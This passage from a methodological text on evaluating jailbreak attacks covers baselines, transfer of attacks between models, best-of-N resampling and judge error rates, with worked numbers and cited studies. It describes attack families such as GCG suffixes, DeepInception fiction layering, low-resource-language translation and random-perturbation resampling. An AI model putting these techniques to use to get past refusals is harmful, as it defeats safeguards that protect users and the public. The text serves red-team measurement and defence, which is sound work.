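A harmful request that the model answers without any attack is different because it exposes a real fault, arguably a worse one than a jailbreak, since anybody can exploit it. Deleting such requests without reporting them would make the model look safer than it is. But they shouldn't count as successes for the attack either, so the tester has to report the baseline rate and separate it from what the attack achieved.

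The baseline has to come from the same model and the same requests as the attack. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) sent seven models requests from five published lists with no attack added. Vicuna-7B gave harmful responses to 2.5% of one list and 35% of another. Koala-7B's rate ranged from 9% to 32% across the lists, while Llama2-7B-Chat gave no harmful responses to any of them. A baseline taken from another paper could therefore easily be wrong by more than the effect of the attack.

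Meade and colleagues subtract the baseline, reporting the attack success rate with the attack minus the rate without it. In the example, that is 30% − 10%, or 20 percentage points. They do this because the rate under attack does not by itself show whether the attack had any effect. On the list where Koala-7B's baseline was 32%, a rate of 35% under attack would mean that the attack had added only three points.

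One option is to count only requests that the model does not fulfil without an attack. Ball and colleagues do this in their charts of which suffixes work on which requests. In the novels example, this means dividing the 40 new successes by the 180 endings the target did not reveal without the attack, which gives 22%.

The two methods are closely related. If *b* is the baseline rate, and the target still answers under attack everything that it answers plainly, then

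share of refusals overcome = (t − b) / (1 − b)

or 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22. With a low baseline it hardly matters which method the tester uses. With a high one it matters a lot. A rise from 52% to 72% is also 20 points, but it means that about 42% of the model's refusals gave way. Subtraction therefore favours models with high baselines, since a model that already answers half of all harmful requests has only the other half left to lose. Leaving the requests out avoids this, but then each target has its own set of requests. Of the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, about 110 would remain for Llama 2 and about 77 for Vicuna. Those 77 would presumably be the requests that Vicuna refuses most firmly, so a comparison between the two models would not be a fair one.

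Researchers on image classifiers have long dealt with this by keeping only the images that all the models in the study classify correctly before any attack. Liu and colleagues and Ozbulak and colleagues both did this. An image that the target already misclassifies would count as a successful attack no matter what the attacker did to it. An image that the source already misclassifies is no use either, because an untargeted attack aims only to cause a misclassification.

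The equivalent for chatbots is to keep only requests that both the source and the target refuse when no attack is added. Ball and colleagues do this in their chart of transfer between Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. They drop requests that the target fulfils without a suffix, and also suffixes made for requests that the source fulfils without one. If the source would have answered anyway, the search for an attack could have "succeeded" with a string that does nothing. Their statistical analysis appears to keep all 100 requests, so the paper uses two denominators. The 32% in the example is slightly less strict, because the tester never tried the requests on the source without an attack, so some of the 106 attacks that "worked" there may not have been needed.

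Under this convention, the rate applies only to requests that every model in the study refuses, and adding one weak model can shrink that set considerably. Including Vicuna, for example, removes more than half of the list of 160. The reduced set is wrong for estimating an attacker's chances, because real attackers also want the answers that are easy to get.

This is the right set for asking whether two models share a weakness. Once the 20 endings that the target gave when asked plainly are removed, attacks that worked on the source succeed on the target 32% of the time (34 of 106), and attacks that failed on the source succeed 8% of the time (6 of 74). With those endings included, the rates were 40% and 15%. The difference between the rates is about the same, but including those endings made the relative difference look smaller. Without them, attacks that worked on the source are about four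 times as likely to succeed on the target as attacks that failed there, instead of less than three times.

### Gains and losses under attack

So far the attack has only ever helped the attacker. But an attack can also make a model refuse a request that it would have answered if asked plainly, because the strange wording or the jailbreak's familiar shape puts the model on its guard. Suppose the target gives away 50 new endings under attack but now refuses 10 of the 20 it had given away before. The total is still 60, and the difference from the baseline is still 20 points:

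t − b = (requests gained − requests lost) / all requests

Subtracting losses from gains gives 40 both for an attack that gains 40 and loses none and for one that gains 50 and loses 10. The difference matters to an attacker, who can also ask plainly and collect 70 endings instead of 60, and to the developer, who has 50 broken refusals to explain instead of 40. Dividing gains by only the 180 requests that the target refused when asked plainly shows the difference (28% against 22%) but leaves out the 10 losses.

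Meade and colleagues also set any negative difference to zero, so an attack that backfires looks the same as one that does nothing. This can also raise averages. If three attacks change the rate by +8, 0 and −8 points, their average effect is zero, but setting the −8 to zero first makes it 2.7 points. Meade and colleagues were arguing that such attacks often fail to transfer, so any bias of this kind worked against their conclusion. It would be more worrying in a paper arguing the opposite.

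Losses do occur in practice. The clearest evidence comes from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a test published by a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks. The benchmark gives the model each of 264 requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm, once unchanged and again in versions transformed by known jailbreak techniques, with the same settings and judge each time. Its main measure of the attacks' effect is the "resilience gap", the share of safe responses to the plain requests minus the share under attack. Meade and colleagues calculate the same difference, except that the resilience gap can go below zero.

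Across eight downloadable models and 11 attacks, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% when the models were asked plainly to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The three smaller models had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged roughly zero. Three of those five (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than when asked plainly.

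Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps, but their results don't show which of them apply. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused them. They may have misunderstood requests that the attacks had encoded or disguised, and so given harmless answers by accident. Or the judge may have misunderstood disguised responses and marked them as safe. Only the first is a strength of the model, and Maple and colleagues warn that a developer can train a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when its content is harmless, and that a system that does nothing is trivially safe. A paired design at least lets a tester find the requests that a model answered when asked plainly but not under attack. Reading the responses to those attacks should often show whether the model refused or was confused.

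The results for the different kinds of harm show how much a gap can depend on the baseline. Under attack, the rates of unsafe responses were all fairly close together, from 14.78% to 22.66%. The baselines were not:

| Kind of harm | Unsafe when asked plainly | Unsafe under attack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
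| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Violent crime had the largest gap between the rates of unsafe responses with and without an attack, but its rate under attack was below the average of 18.65%. The gap was so large because the models almost always refused these requests when asked plainly, which left the attacks the most refusals to break. The gap measures how much the attacks raised the unsafe rate, so a large one doesn't mean that an attacker is most likely to succeed there. MLCommons seems right to grade systems on the rate of unsafe responses under attack, relative to a reference model, and to use the gap to show how much of that rate the attacks produced.

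The baseline is also the less reliable of the two numbers. The 1.56% for violent crimes is only three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight models. The baseline also depends on how the benchmark's makers chose the requests. They tried about 12,000 candidates on 12 systems and kept only those that drew an unsafe response from at least two, to ensure that every request could elicit harm. Among these, they preferred requests that most systems handled safely, so that there would be safe responses for an attack to change. This is sensible for testing attacks, but it means the 11.08% doesn't estimate how often these models give unsafe answers to harmful requests in general.

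Subtraction also doesn't remove the judge's mistakes if the judge makes more of them on one set of responses than on the other. Among responses to attacks, the benchmark's judge flagged as unsafe 37.9% of those that people had labelled safe, and Maple and colleagues say that responses to attacks are harder to judge than responses to plain requests. If false alarms are more common under attack, they account for some of the gap.

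### Which counts to publish

A tester can leave the choice of denominator to the reader by reporting eight counts, which are enough to calculate every figure in this section. Four cover the attacks that worked on the source, and four cover those that failed there. Each set gives the number of requests the target answered both when asked plainly and under attack, only when asked plainly, only under attack, and neither time. For the 200 novels, the counts in that order are 14, 0, 34 and 72 for the attacks that worked, and 6, 0, 6 and 68 for those that failed. A tester who also asks the source plainly can split each count by whether the source answered, and so apply the image researchers' convention as well.

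The tester also has to run each request once on each model without an attack, which is little work compared with making the attacks. Most of the extra work is saving the results for each request separately. Readers can't reconstruct the eight counts from a paper that gives only an average rate for each model.

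## Counting attempts and allowing for random responses

The eight counts record each request as either answered or refused, but a chatbot may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. A language model writes its response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. If a refusal and an answer are both plausible ways to begin, the same input will sometimes produce either. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, and higher temperatures increase the chance of drawing unlikely ones.

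In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 plain harmful requests to four downloadable models, 20 times each, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. The range was 13% to 24% across the five responses at temperature 1.0, and 5% to 12% even at temperature 0, probably because of rounding differences in the hardware and partly because the judge was inconsistent. Chouldechova and colleagues also got varying text from settings that should have made the output identical.

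### One attempt or at least one success

Let p be the probability that a single response to a given request counts as a success. The one-shot rate is the success rate when each request gets one response, so it estimates the average of p over the requests. The at-least-once rate is the share of requests on which at least one of K attempts succeeds.

For one request, the second rate follows from the first. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so

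P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.01 of success, as in an example from Nguyen and colleagues, 90 attempts will succeed at least once about 60% of the time, even though the model hasn't become any weaker. This calculation assumes that p stays the same, which means that the attacker starts a new conversation each time, doesn't learn from the refusals, and doesn't get locked out.

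The formula holds for one request, and requests differ in difficulty. On Llama 3.1 8B, for example, Larsen's judge gave very mixed labels to requests for copyrighted text and almost always the same label to requests about self-harm. The average of p therefore doesn't settle the at-least-once rate. These three imaginary lists all have a one-shot rate of 5%:

| List of requests | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
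|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.05 for every request | 5% | 64% | 99% |
| p = 0.1 for half of them, 0 for the rest | 5% | 44% | 50% |
| p = 1 for one request in 20, 0 for the rest | 5% | 5% | 5% |

In the second list, each vulnerable request succeeds at least once in 20 attempts with probability 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. Only half the requests are vulnerable, so the rate for the whole list is 44%. Putting the average p into the formula gives 64%, the same as for the first list. That is the highest rate possible with that average, and it is a poor estimate whenever some requests are much harder than others.

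Chouldechova and colleagues saw a real case of this when they sent each of 100 plain requests to Llama 2 13B Chat 49 times under each of many combinations of settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the at-least-once rate rose with the temperature. Raising the temperature lowered p for many requests but raised it from almost zero to slightly above zero for others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but over 49 attempts even a small p gives a good chance of at least one success.

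### Comparing rates from different numbers of attempts

The published comparison of 89% with 31% that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised was between two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, Generation Exploitation and GCG. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the model's settings. It collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request, and a scoring model picked the most promising one for the judge. GCG searches for a suffix to the request that makes the model comply. It refined the suffix over 500 steps, but the judge was given only one response, to the final suffix.

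A request with a p of 1% has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Generation Exploitation could therefore have scored 89% even if each of its responses was much less likely to succeed than GCG's single one. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 attempts, using suffixes from different steps of its search.

Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests, using the judge that follows the StrongREJECT instructions. DeepInception, which wraps the request in layers of fiction, succeeded on 32% of the requests with one response each. An attack that rewords the request succeeded on 64%, but it ran five separate searches of up to five rounds each. When the researchers limited both attacks to five responses, DeepInception rose to 66% and the rewording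 attack fell to 16%. The rewording attack also had one starting point instead of five, so the smaller number of responses may not explain the whole fall. The researchers did not repeat the runs.

DeepInception's rise from 32% to 66% also suggests that some requests were harder than others. If each response had had a 32% chance of success on every request, five responses would have brought the rate to about 85%.

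Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, which one does better may depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared random changes to a request's text with the ADV-LLM attack on GPT-4.1-mini. The random changes did worse with one attempt but had overtaken ADV-LLM by 15 attempts.

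### Asking the plain request again and again

If an attack gets 50 attempts, a baseline from a single unaltered request is too easy to beat. A resampling control sends the unaltered request 50 times too, with the same settings and judge, and, as with the attack, counts the request as a success if any response succeeds.

Chouldechova and colleagues ran such a test on Llama 2 7B Chat, using the 160 requests whose harmfulness they had questioned. The original evaluation of 17 attacks had reported a baseline of 31% from single responses. Its best attack reached 88% with about 50 attempts per request, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Sending each plain request 50 times at temperature 2.0 reached 83%. The two evaluations used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% are not strictly comparable. Temperature 2.0 is also very high, and people using an ordinary chatbot can't set the temperature.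 Still, an attack that scores 60% with 50 attempts hasn't been shown to work better than repeating the plain request.

Nguyen and colleagues used a more ordinary temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running downloadable models. They sent each of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times. With one response per request, none of their three evaluation methods detected any successes. With 100, the check for refusal phrases detected at least one success on every request, a trained classifier on 80% of them, and the StrongREJECT judge on 50%. After reading responses themselves, the researchers informally estimated the figure at about 42%. Some responses that the phrase check counted as successes were incoherent, and false positives accumulate with more responses.

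The 50% from plain asking is higher than the score of any of the eight attacks in the study on that model with the same judge, the best of which was DeepInception at 30%. But plain asking had 100 responses per request and DeepInception had only one, so the scores don't show that plain asking is the better method.

Resampling explains much less of the success of some other attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) introduced an attack that sends the same request repeatedly with random changes, such as shuffled letters and odd capitals. With 500 attempts per request, it succeeded on 24% to 68% of 159 requests to three commercial models. Those rates were 3.5 to 22 times as high as the rates from repeating the plain request 500 times at the same temperature. The random changes clearly mattered, but the attack's success rates alone could not have shown this.

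### How the rate grows with more attempts

On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Hughes and colleagues' attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. This growth is slow compared with the formula, in which the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that such slow growth is compatible with the formula. Each request follows it, but the attack soon succeeds on the easy requests, and further growth in the average success rate then depends on requests with a very small p.

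A simple case shows the effect. Suppose the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the chance of K failures over all the requests gives

average of (1 − p)^K = 1 / (K + 1)

so 10% of the requests are still unbroken after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. If p were 0.5 for every request, which is the same average, only 0.2% would be unbroken after 9. A decline in proportion to a power of K is called a power law, and it's much slower than an exponential one.

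Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, describe the unbroken share after many attempts as approximately

C × K^(−ν) × e^(−μK)

where C is a constant, ν depends on how many requests are nearly impossible to break, and μ is above zero only if even the hardest request has some minimum chance of success on each attempt. For plain requests they found μ to be about zero, which leaves the power law. Adding attack strings could make the unbroken share fall faster, as it did on Llama 3.2 3B. On a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, the power law held even under attack.

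Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both parts of this description. In tests with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, ν kept rising with K, so there was no fixed power law. Biroli attributes the faster fall at the end to the finite number of requests. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every request, the curve follows the single hardest one, which obeys the exponential formula. With fewer requests, the fast fall began sooner, as this explanation predicts. The explanation is convincing for Biroli's data, which came from small downloadable models and mostly from noise added to a model's internal representation of the text. It is less certain to account for the Kempner results.

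A short experiment can sometimes predict the result of a long one. Feng and colleagues used 100 responses per request to predict the rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of less than 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a version of their approach but dropped it because the fitted curve didn't match even the rate already measured at 100 attempts. Many requests in that experiment had never succeeded. After a hundred failures, a tester can't tell whether p is 0 or 0.001, yet a request with a p of 0.001 would almost certainly succeed at least once in 10,000 attempts. It is safer to end the curve at the largest number of attempts made and to label anything beyond it as a forecast.

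### Attempts on the source

A transfer experiment makes attempts on a source model and a target model, and the number of attempts on the source affects which attacks count as having worked there. Suppose there are 200 novels with one attack for each, and p is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. 100 of the attacks are strong, with p = 0.5 on the source and 0.4 on the target, and the other 100 are weak, with p = 0.05 on the source and 0 on the target.

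With one source response per attack, about 50 strong attacks and 5 weak ones work. The tester sends those 55 to the target once each, and 20 succeed, so the conditional transfer rate is 36%. With 20 source responses per attack, nearly all the strong attacks and about 64 of the weak ones work at least once. Of these 164 attacks, 40 succeed on the target, so the conditional rate falls to 24% even though the models and attacks are the same. The transfer rate over all 200 attacks is 20% in both cases because it doesn't depend on which attacks the tester keeps.

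Attacks can also appear to transfer poorly because the source model was given more attempts than the target. If the source and target were the same model and every attack had a probability of p = 0.2 of succeeding on each attempt, ten attempts per request would give a source rate of 89%, while one attempt would give a target rate of 20%. Dividing the target rate by the source rate would suggest that the attacks had lost more than three-quarters of their effect.

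When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts to the same model again, they got a harmful response only about 20% of the time. Many of those prompts had presumably succeeded by chance the first time. If such prompts succeed on another model 20% of the time with one response each, they work as well there as on the source model. The tester should therefore retest the chosen attacks on the source, collecting as many new responses as from the target, and compare the target's success rate with the rate from this retest.

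Angell and colleagues collected ten responses to every input from each of their 20 models. They graded an attack by its average score over the ten responses on the source model, and by its highest score on the target. The average makes sense for the source because it separates an attack that usually works from one that worked once. Using the highest score on the target means an attack counts as successful there if it works at least once in ten tries, so their findings apply to an attacker who is prepared to try ten times.

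### Attempts on the target

"Ten attempts" on the target can mean ten responses to one attack or one response to each of ten attacks. Biroli treats these as separate quantities. If the attacker tries N random wordings of a request and collects M responses to each, the chance of at least one success is

1 − [average of (1 − p)^M over the wordings]^N

Suppose half of the possible wordings have p = 0.2 and the other half never work. Ten responses to one random wording include at least one success 45% of the time, because the attacker may have picked a wording that never works. One response to each of ten random wordings gives at least one success 65% of the time. A paper should therefore report both N and M, not just their product.

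None of these formulas applies if the attacker uses the target's responses to improve the next attempt, because p then changes from one attempt to the next. Feedback can make even a small number of attempts effective. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 89.8% on downloadable models with only ten queries per request. If an attacker brings an attack from the source and then revises it on the target, the success rate of the first attempt measures transfer, and the later gain measures how much access to the target helps. The tester can report both from the same run.

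The at-least-once rate also assumes that the attacker recognises a success. A thief who tricks an agent into making a payment will see the money arrive. But someone who asks a chatbot 20 times for the culprit in a novel and gets six different names won't know which is right, even if the judge, who has read the novel, finds the correct name among them. The at-least-once rate is too high for this kind of attacker.

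### A curve with matched attempts

Instead of choosing one number of attempts, a tester can plot the at-least-once rate against K, for instance at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 attempts. For a transfer claim the graph needs three lines, all with the same requests, judge and range of K, and without feedback:

- the attacks from the source, tried on the target;
- the plain requests, repeated on the target (the resampling control);
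- the same attacks, retested on the source.

The gap between the top of the control and the attacks' line on the target shows how much the attacks add beyond repeated attempts. The gap between the attacks' two lines shows how much effectiveness they lose when moved to the target. Testers should match the deployed system's settings as far as they know them, because temperature alone can change the shape of every line.

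The tester doesn't have to run a new experiment for each K. Suppose a request has n saved responses, of which c are successes. The chance that K of them, picked at random, include at least one success is

1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. Biroli uses the same calculation. With 2 successes in 20 responses, the estimate for five attempts is 45%. The tester averages these estimates over the requests to get one point on the curve. This only works if the experiment collects all n responses and doesn't stop at the first success, as many attack programs do to save money.

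*Depth, Not Breadth* shows that comparing attacks at only one number of attempts can be misleading. On a Llama model without defences, an attack labelled "code" succeeded 50% of the time with one attempt and 95% with 100. Best-of-N, the attack by Hughes and colleagues, rose from 11% to 89%, so the gap between the two attacks shrank from 39 points to 6. With a defence called SAGE, the gap grew from 5 points to 64. The choice of attack would therefore seem to matter mainly on the undefended model if only one attempt were measured, but mainly on the defended model if only 100 were.

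One attempt can take much more work than another. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that a GCG search may take 500 steps while a persuasive rewrite takes one, and proposes discounting the success rate for the number of steps. But someone has to decide how heavily to discount each step, and the answer differs between an attacker with a data centre and one with a laptop. It seems better to follow Nguyen and colleagues, who recommend recording the different kinds of work separately. For a transfer experiment, that means recording at least the responses from the source, the responses from the target, and any calls to other models that write or grade the attacks.

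### When a one-shot rate is the right figure

Some attackers get only one chance. For example, an agent may read an email with hidden instructions once and never open it again. The at-least-once rate would then overestimate the danger.

The one-shot rate is also the right rate for estimating how many people an attack will harm. If 10,000 agents each read the same poisoned web page once and p is 0.01, about 100 of them will obey the attacker. The chance that at least one obeys is practically 100%, which is useful to know but doesn't measure the number of victims.

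For questions about a shared weakness, the average p for each request is usually more informative than whether any attempt succeeded. After 50 attempts, requests with p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 both count as successes almost every time, which hides the difference between them.

Averaging the successes over 10 or 20 responses per request estimates a one-shot rate with less random error than using a single response, and the saved responses also provide the data for the curve. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0 agreed with the verdict from repeated sampling only about 90% of the time.

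## Judging responses from different target models

Every success rate depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes. In a transfer study, the most damaging mistakes are the ones a judge makes more often on one model's responses than on another's, because they look like a difference between the models.

There are four common kinds of judge. The simplest is a program that checks for refusal phrases. The second is a classifier, a model trained on examples labelled by people to score each response. The third is a general-purpose language model given written scoring instructions, called a rubric. The fourth is a human judge. Human judges are the usual standard for checking the other three, though they are slow and expensive and sometimes disagree.

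A program that detects refusals by searching for listed phrases can make more mistakes on one target than on another. Suppose chatbot A refuses to give away a novel's ending by writing "I'm sorry, I can't spoil that", while chatbot B writes "You'll have to read it!" If the list contains "I'm sorry" but nothing that matches B's wording, the program correctly counts A's refusals as failed attacks but wrongly counts B's as successful ones.

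Nguyen and colleagues compared three of these kinds of judge on eight attacks. The judges disagreed most on an attack that translates the request into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu or Guarani and then translates the response back into English. The table shows success rates over 150 cases (50 requests to each of three models).

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Rubric model |
|---|---|---|---|
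| Translation | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception (layers of fiction) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

The translation attack ranked first of the eight with the phrase list and the classifier, and last with the rubric model. The researchers then read the 50 Vicuna-7B responses that the classifier had scored. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English, probably because it treated the foreign text as a translation exercise. Such a response contains no refusal phrase and repeats the request's harmful words. The classifier had counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were only translations, which no sensible definition of success would include.

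The classifier found no successes for DeepInception, so it isn't simply more lenient than the rubric model. These results also don't prove that the rubric model is right. Its instructions come from StrongREJECT, but Nguyen and colleagues gave them to a different model, Qwen3-30B, whose accuracy at this task nobody had checked. Qwen3-30B also wrote the prompts for the persuasion attack, which scored highest with the rubric.

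Judges disagree partly because they are built with different definitions of success, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out about six widely used judges. To find a judge's mistakes, the tester has to choose a definition first and then compare the judge's verdicts with those of people who apply it. In one such comparison, *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) found that widely used judges based on GPT-4 overestimated success rates by an average of 27%.

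### From the measured rate to the true rate

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

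The first term is the real successes that the judge recognises, and the second is the failures that it wrongly counts. The right-hand side is the same as FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, so subtracting FPR and dividing gives

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This method is a classic way to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical screening, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges.

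Suppose a tester sends 1,000 attacks to each of two targets, and the judge reports a 30% success rate for both. The judge correctly identifies 90% of the successful attacks on both targets, but it mislabels 5% of the failed attacks as successes on the first target and 15% on the second.

| | First target | Second target |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 294 | 200 |
| Real successes marked as successes | 265 | 180 |
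| Real failures marked as successes | 35 | 120 |
| Total marked as successes | 300 | 300 |

The true success rates are 29% on the first target and 20% on the second. The attacks work almost one and a half times as often on the first target, but the measured rates are the same.

False positives matter most when attacks rarely work, as is common in transfer experiments. If no attack works, the measured success rate equals the judge's false positive rate. At a true success rate of 5%, a one-point increase in the false positive rate adds 0.95 percentage points to the measured rate, while a one-point increase in the true positive rate adds only 0.05.

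A judge's errors distort some comparisons even if its error rates are the same on every model. For example, if a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and attacks truly succeed on 60% of requests to the source and 5% of requests to the target, the judge will report about 58% and 14%. The source still ranks higher, but the gap shrinks from 55 points to 44. The transfer ratio rises from 0.08 to 0.24, so the attacks seem to keep about three times as much of their effect on the target as they really do.

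### Equal accuracy with unequal mistakes

A judge can be equally accurate on every target and still report a difference in success rates where there is none. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each, yet it reports 60% for one system and 46% for the other.

In this example, 50 of the 100 responses from each system are real successes. On one system, the judge misses 5 of them and counts 15 failures as successes, so it reports 60. On the other, it misses 12 and counts 8 failures as successes, so it reports 46. The judge makes 20 mistakes on each system, so its accuracy is the same on both. But the two kinds of mistake offset each other in the measured success rate, so the error in that rate depends only on the difference between them.

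The best-known real case involves Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Maksym Andriushchenko and others, who noticed that this model had a distinctive harmless way of responding. The study's rule-based and GPT-4 judges both often mistook these responses for successful attacks, and rarely made that mistake on other models. Anyone using those judges to compare transfer rates across targets would have overestimated Claude 2.1's vulnerability relative to the rest.

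Other differences between targets may matter too. Chouldechova and colleagues mention earlier findings that measured success rates fall as responses get longer, plausibly because the judge's error rates change with length. They also mention findings that language models favour their own writing when judging, so it seems unwise to use the same model, or closely related models, as judge and target.

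*MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, compared the verdicts of two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama Guard, with human verdicts on five target models. Agreement between GPT-4.1-mini and people was especially low on DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, and Llama Guard wrongly flagged many harmless answers. The attack success rates from two further judges differed by about 30% for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B.

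### The "Coin Flip" audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how judges' accuracy varies with the target and the attack. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests, both without an attack and with four attacks, to four downloadable models (Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B). People then labelled 6,642 of the responses that a classifier trained for StrongREJECT had marked as harmful, and the researchers compared these labels with the verdicts of four other judges.

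The paper gives the number of labels as 6,442 in one place, but the two batches, of 2,370 and 4,272, add up to 6,642. It also swaps two percentages, reporting the 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and the 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. People therefore agreed with the screening classifier on only 22% of the responses it had flagged.

The researchers tested the four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did only slightly better, with an average accuracy that the paper gives as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on the target model. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the larger Gemma.

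Changing the threshold at which a score counts as harmful would not have helped much. On Llama 3.1 8B, the judge JailJudge gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one 64% of the time for the suffix attack GCG, but only 48% of the time for a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to guide its search. Such a search may find responses that the judge wrongly scores as harmful instead of responses that are harmful.

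The judge's errors can inflate the success rate of Best-of-N, the attack that repeats a request with random changes. The researchers allowed it up to 10,000 attempts per request, and the judge could wrongly count any failed attempt as a success. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures, independently each time, will report a success on about 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts even if the attack never works. In one comparison in the audit, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction for false positives and the lowest after it.

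Biroli found the same problem on the 20 requests that were hardest to break. Almost all the successes the judge reported on these requests were false, and it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the responses. At that rate, 100 attempts would produce at least one false success on about three-quarters of such requests. The audit's advice is to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

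Agreement among judges does not guarantee that they are right. The audit found several kinds of request on which the four judges were nearly unanimous but consistently wrong. The researchers also measured each judge's accuracy on responses that the other three had misjudged. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30% on these responses, and another's from 54% to 17%. If the judges' mistakes had been independent, accuracy should not have fallen this far. Because the judges tend to make the same mistakes, a majority vote cannot replace human labels.

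### What the audit's sample leaves out

The paper's claim that judges do little better than a coin flip applies only to the responses that people labelled, all of which the screening classifier had marked as harmful. This sample leaves out the plain refusals that almost any judge gets right. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are obvious refusals and the screening classifier flags the other 100. A second judge that is right about all the refusals and 55 of the flagged responses is 95.5% accurate overall, but only 55% accurate on the flagged responses. Responses that one judge gets wrong are also likely to be hard for another, so the flagged sample contains a larger share of hard cases than the full set.

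The same selection affects the correction. The researchers multiply the measured success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of judged successes that are real. This removes false positives but doesn't put back the successes that the judge missed. The full calculation is

α = measured rate × precision + (1 − measured rate) × share of judged failures that are real successes

Suppose the measured rate is 30% and the judge's precision is 80%. The audit's method gives a corrected rate of 24%. But if 10% of the judged failures are real successes, they add another 7 points, so the true rate is 31% and the correction has made the estimate worse. The audit's corrected rates are best read as lower bounds, and they could rank two targets in the wrong order if the judge misses more successes on one than on the other.

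Ball and colleagues report a much better result for their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with published instructions. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its verdicts, 500 for each of four models, and agreed with 98.65% of them. The judge had marked 557 of these responses as successes and 1,443 as failures, so the sample included many of the easy cases that the audit left out.

Easy cases can't explain the whole difference, though. An agreement rate of 98.65% means 27 disagreements. Even if all 27 were false positives, 95% of the judged successes would still be real, compared with 22% in the audit. The judge and the attacks may explain part of the remaining gap, since Ball and colleagues used only suffixes, which leave the request readable.

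How often the attacks really succeed matters as well, because precision depends on it. Consider a judge that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures. If 20% of responses are real successes, 96% of those it flags are real. If only 3 in 1,000 are, as might happen in a search with thousands of attempts, about 21% are real. The same judge could thus look excellent in one study and terrible in the other. (The assistant's job was to verify the judge's labels, and anyone who sees a verdict before giving their own may be more inclined to agree with it.)

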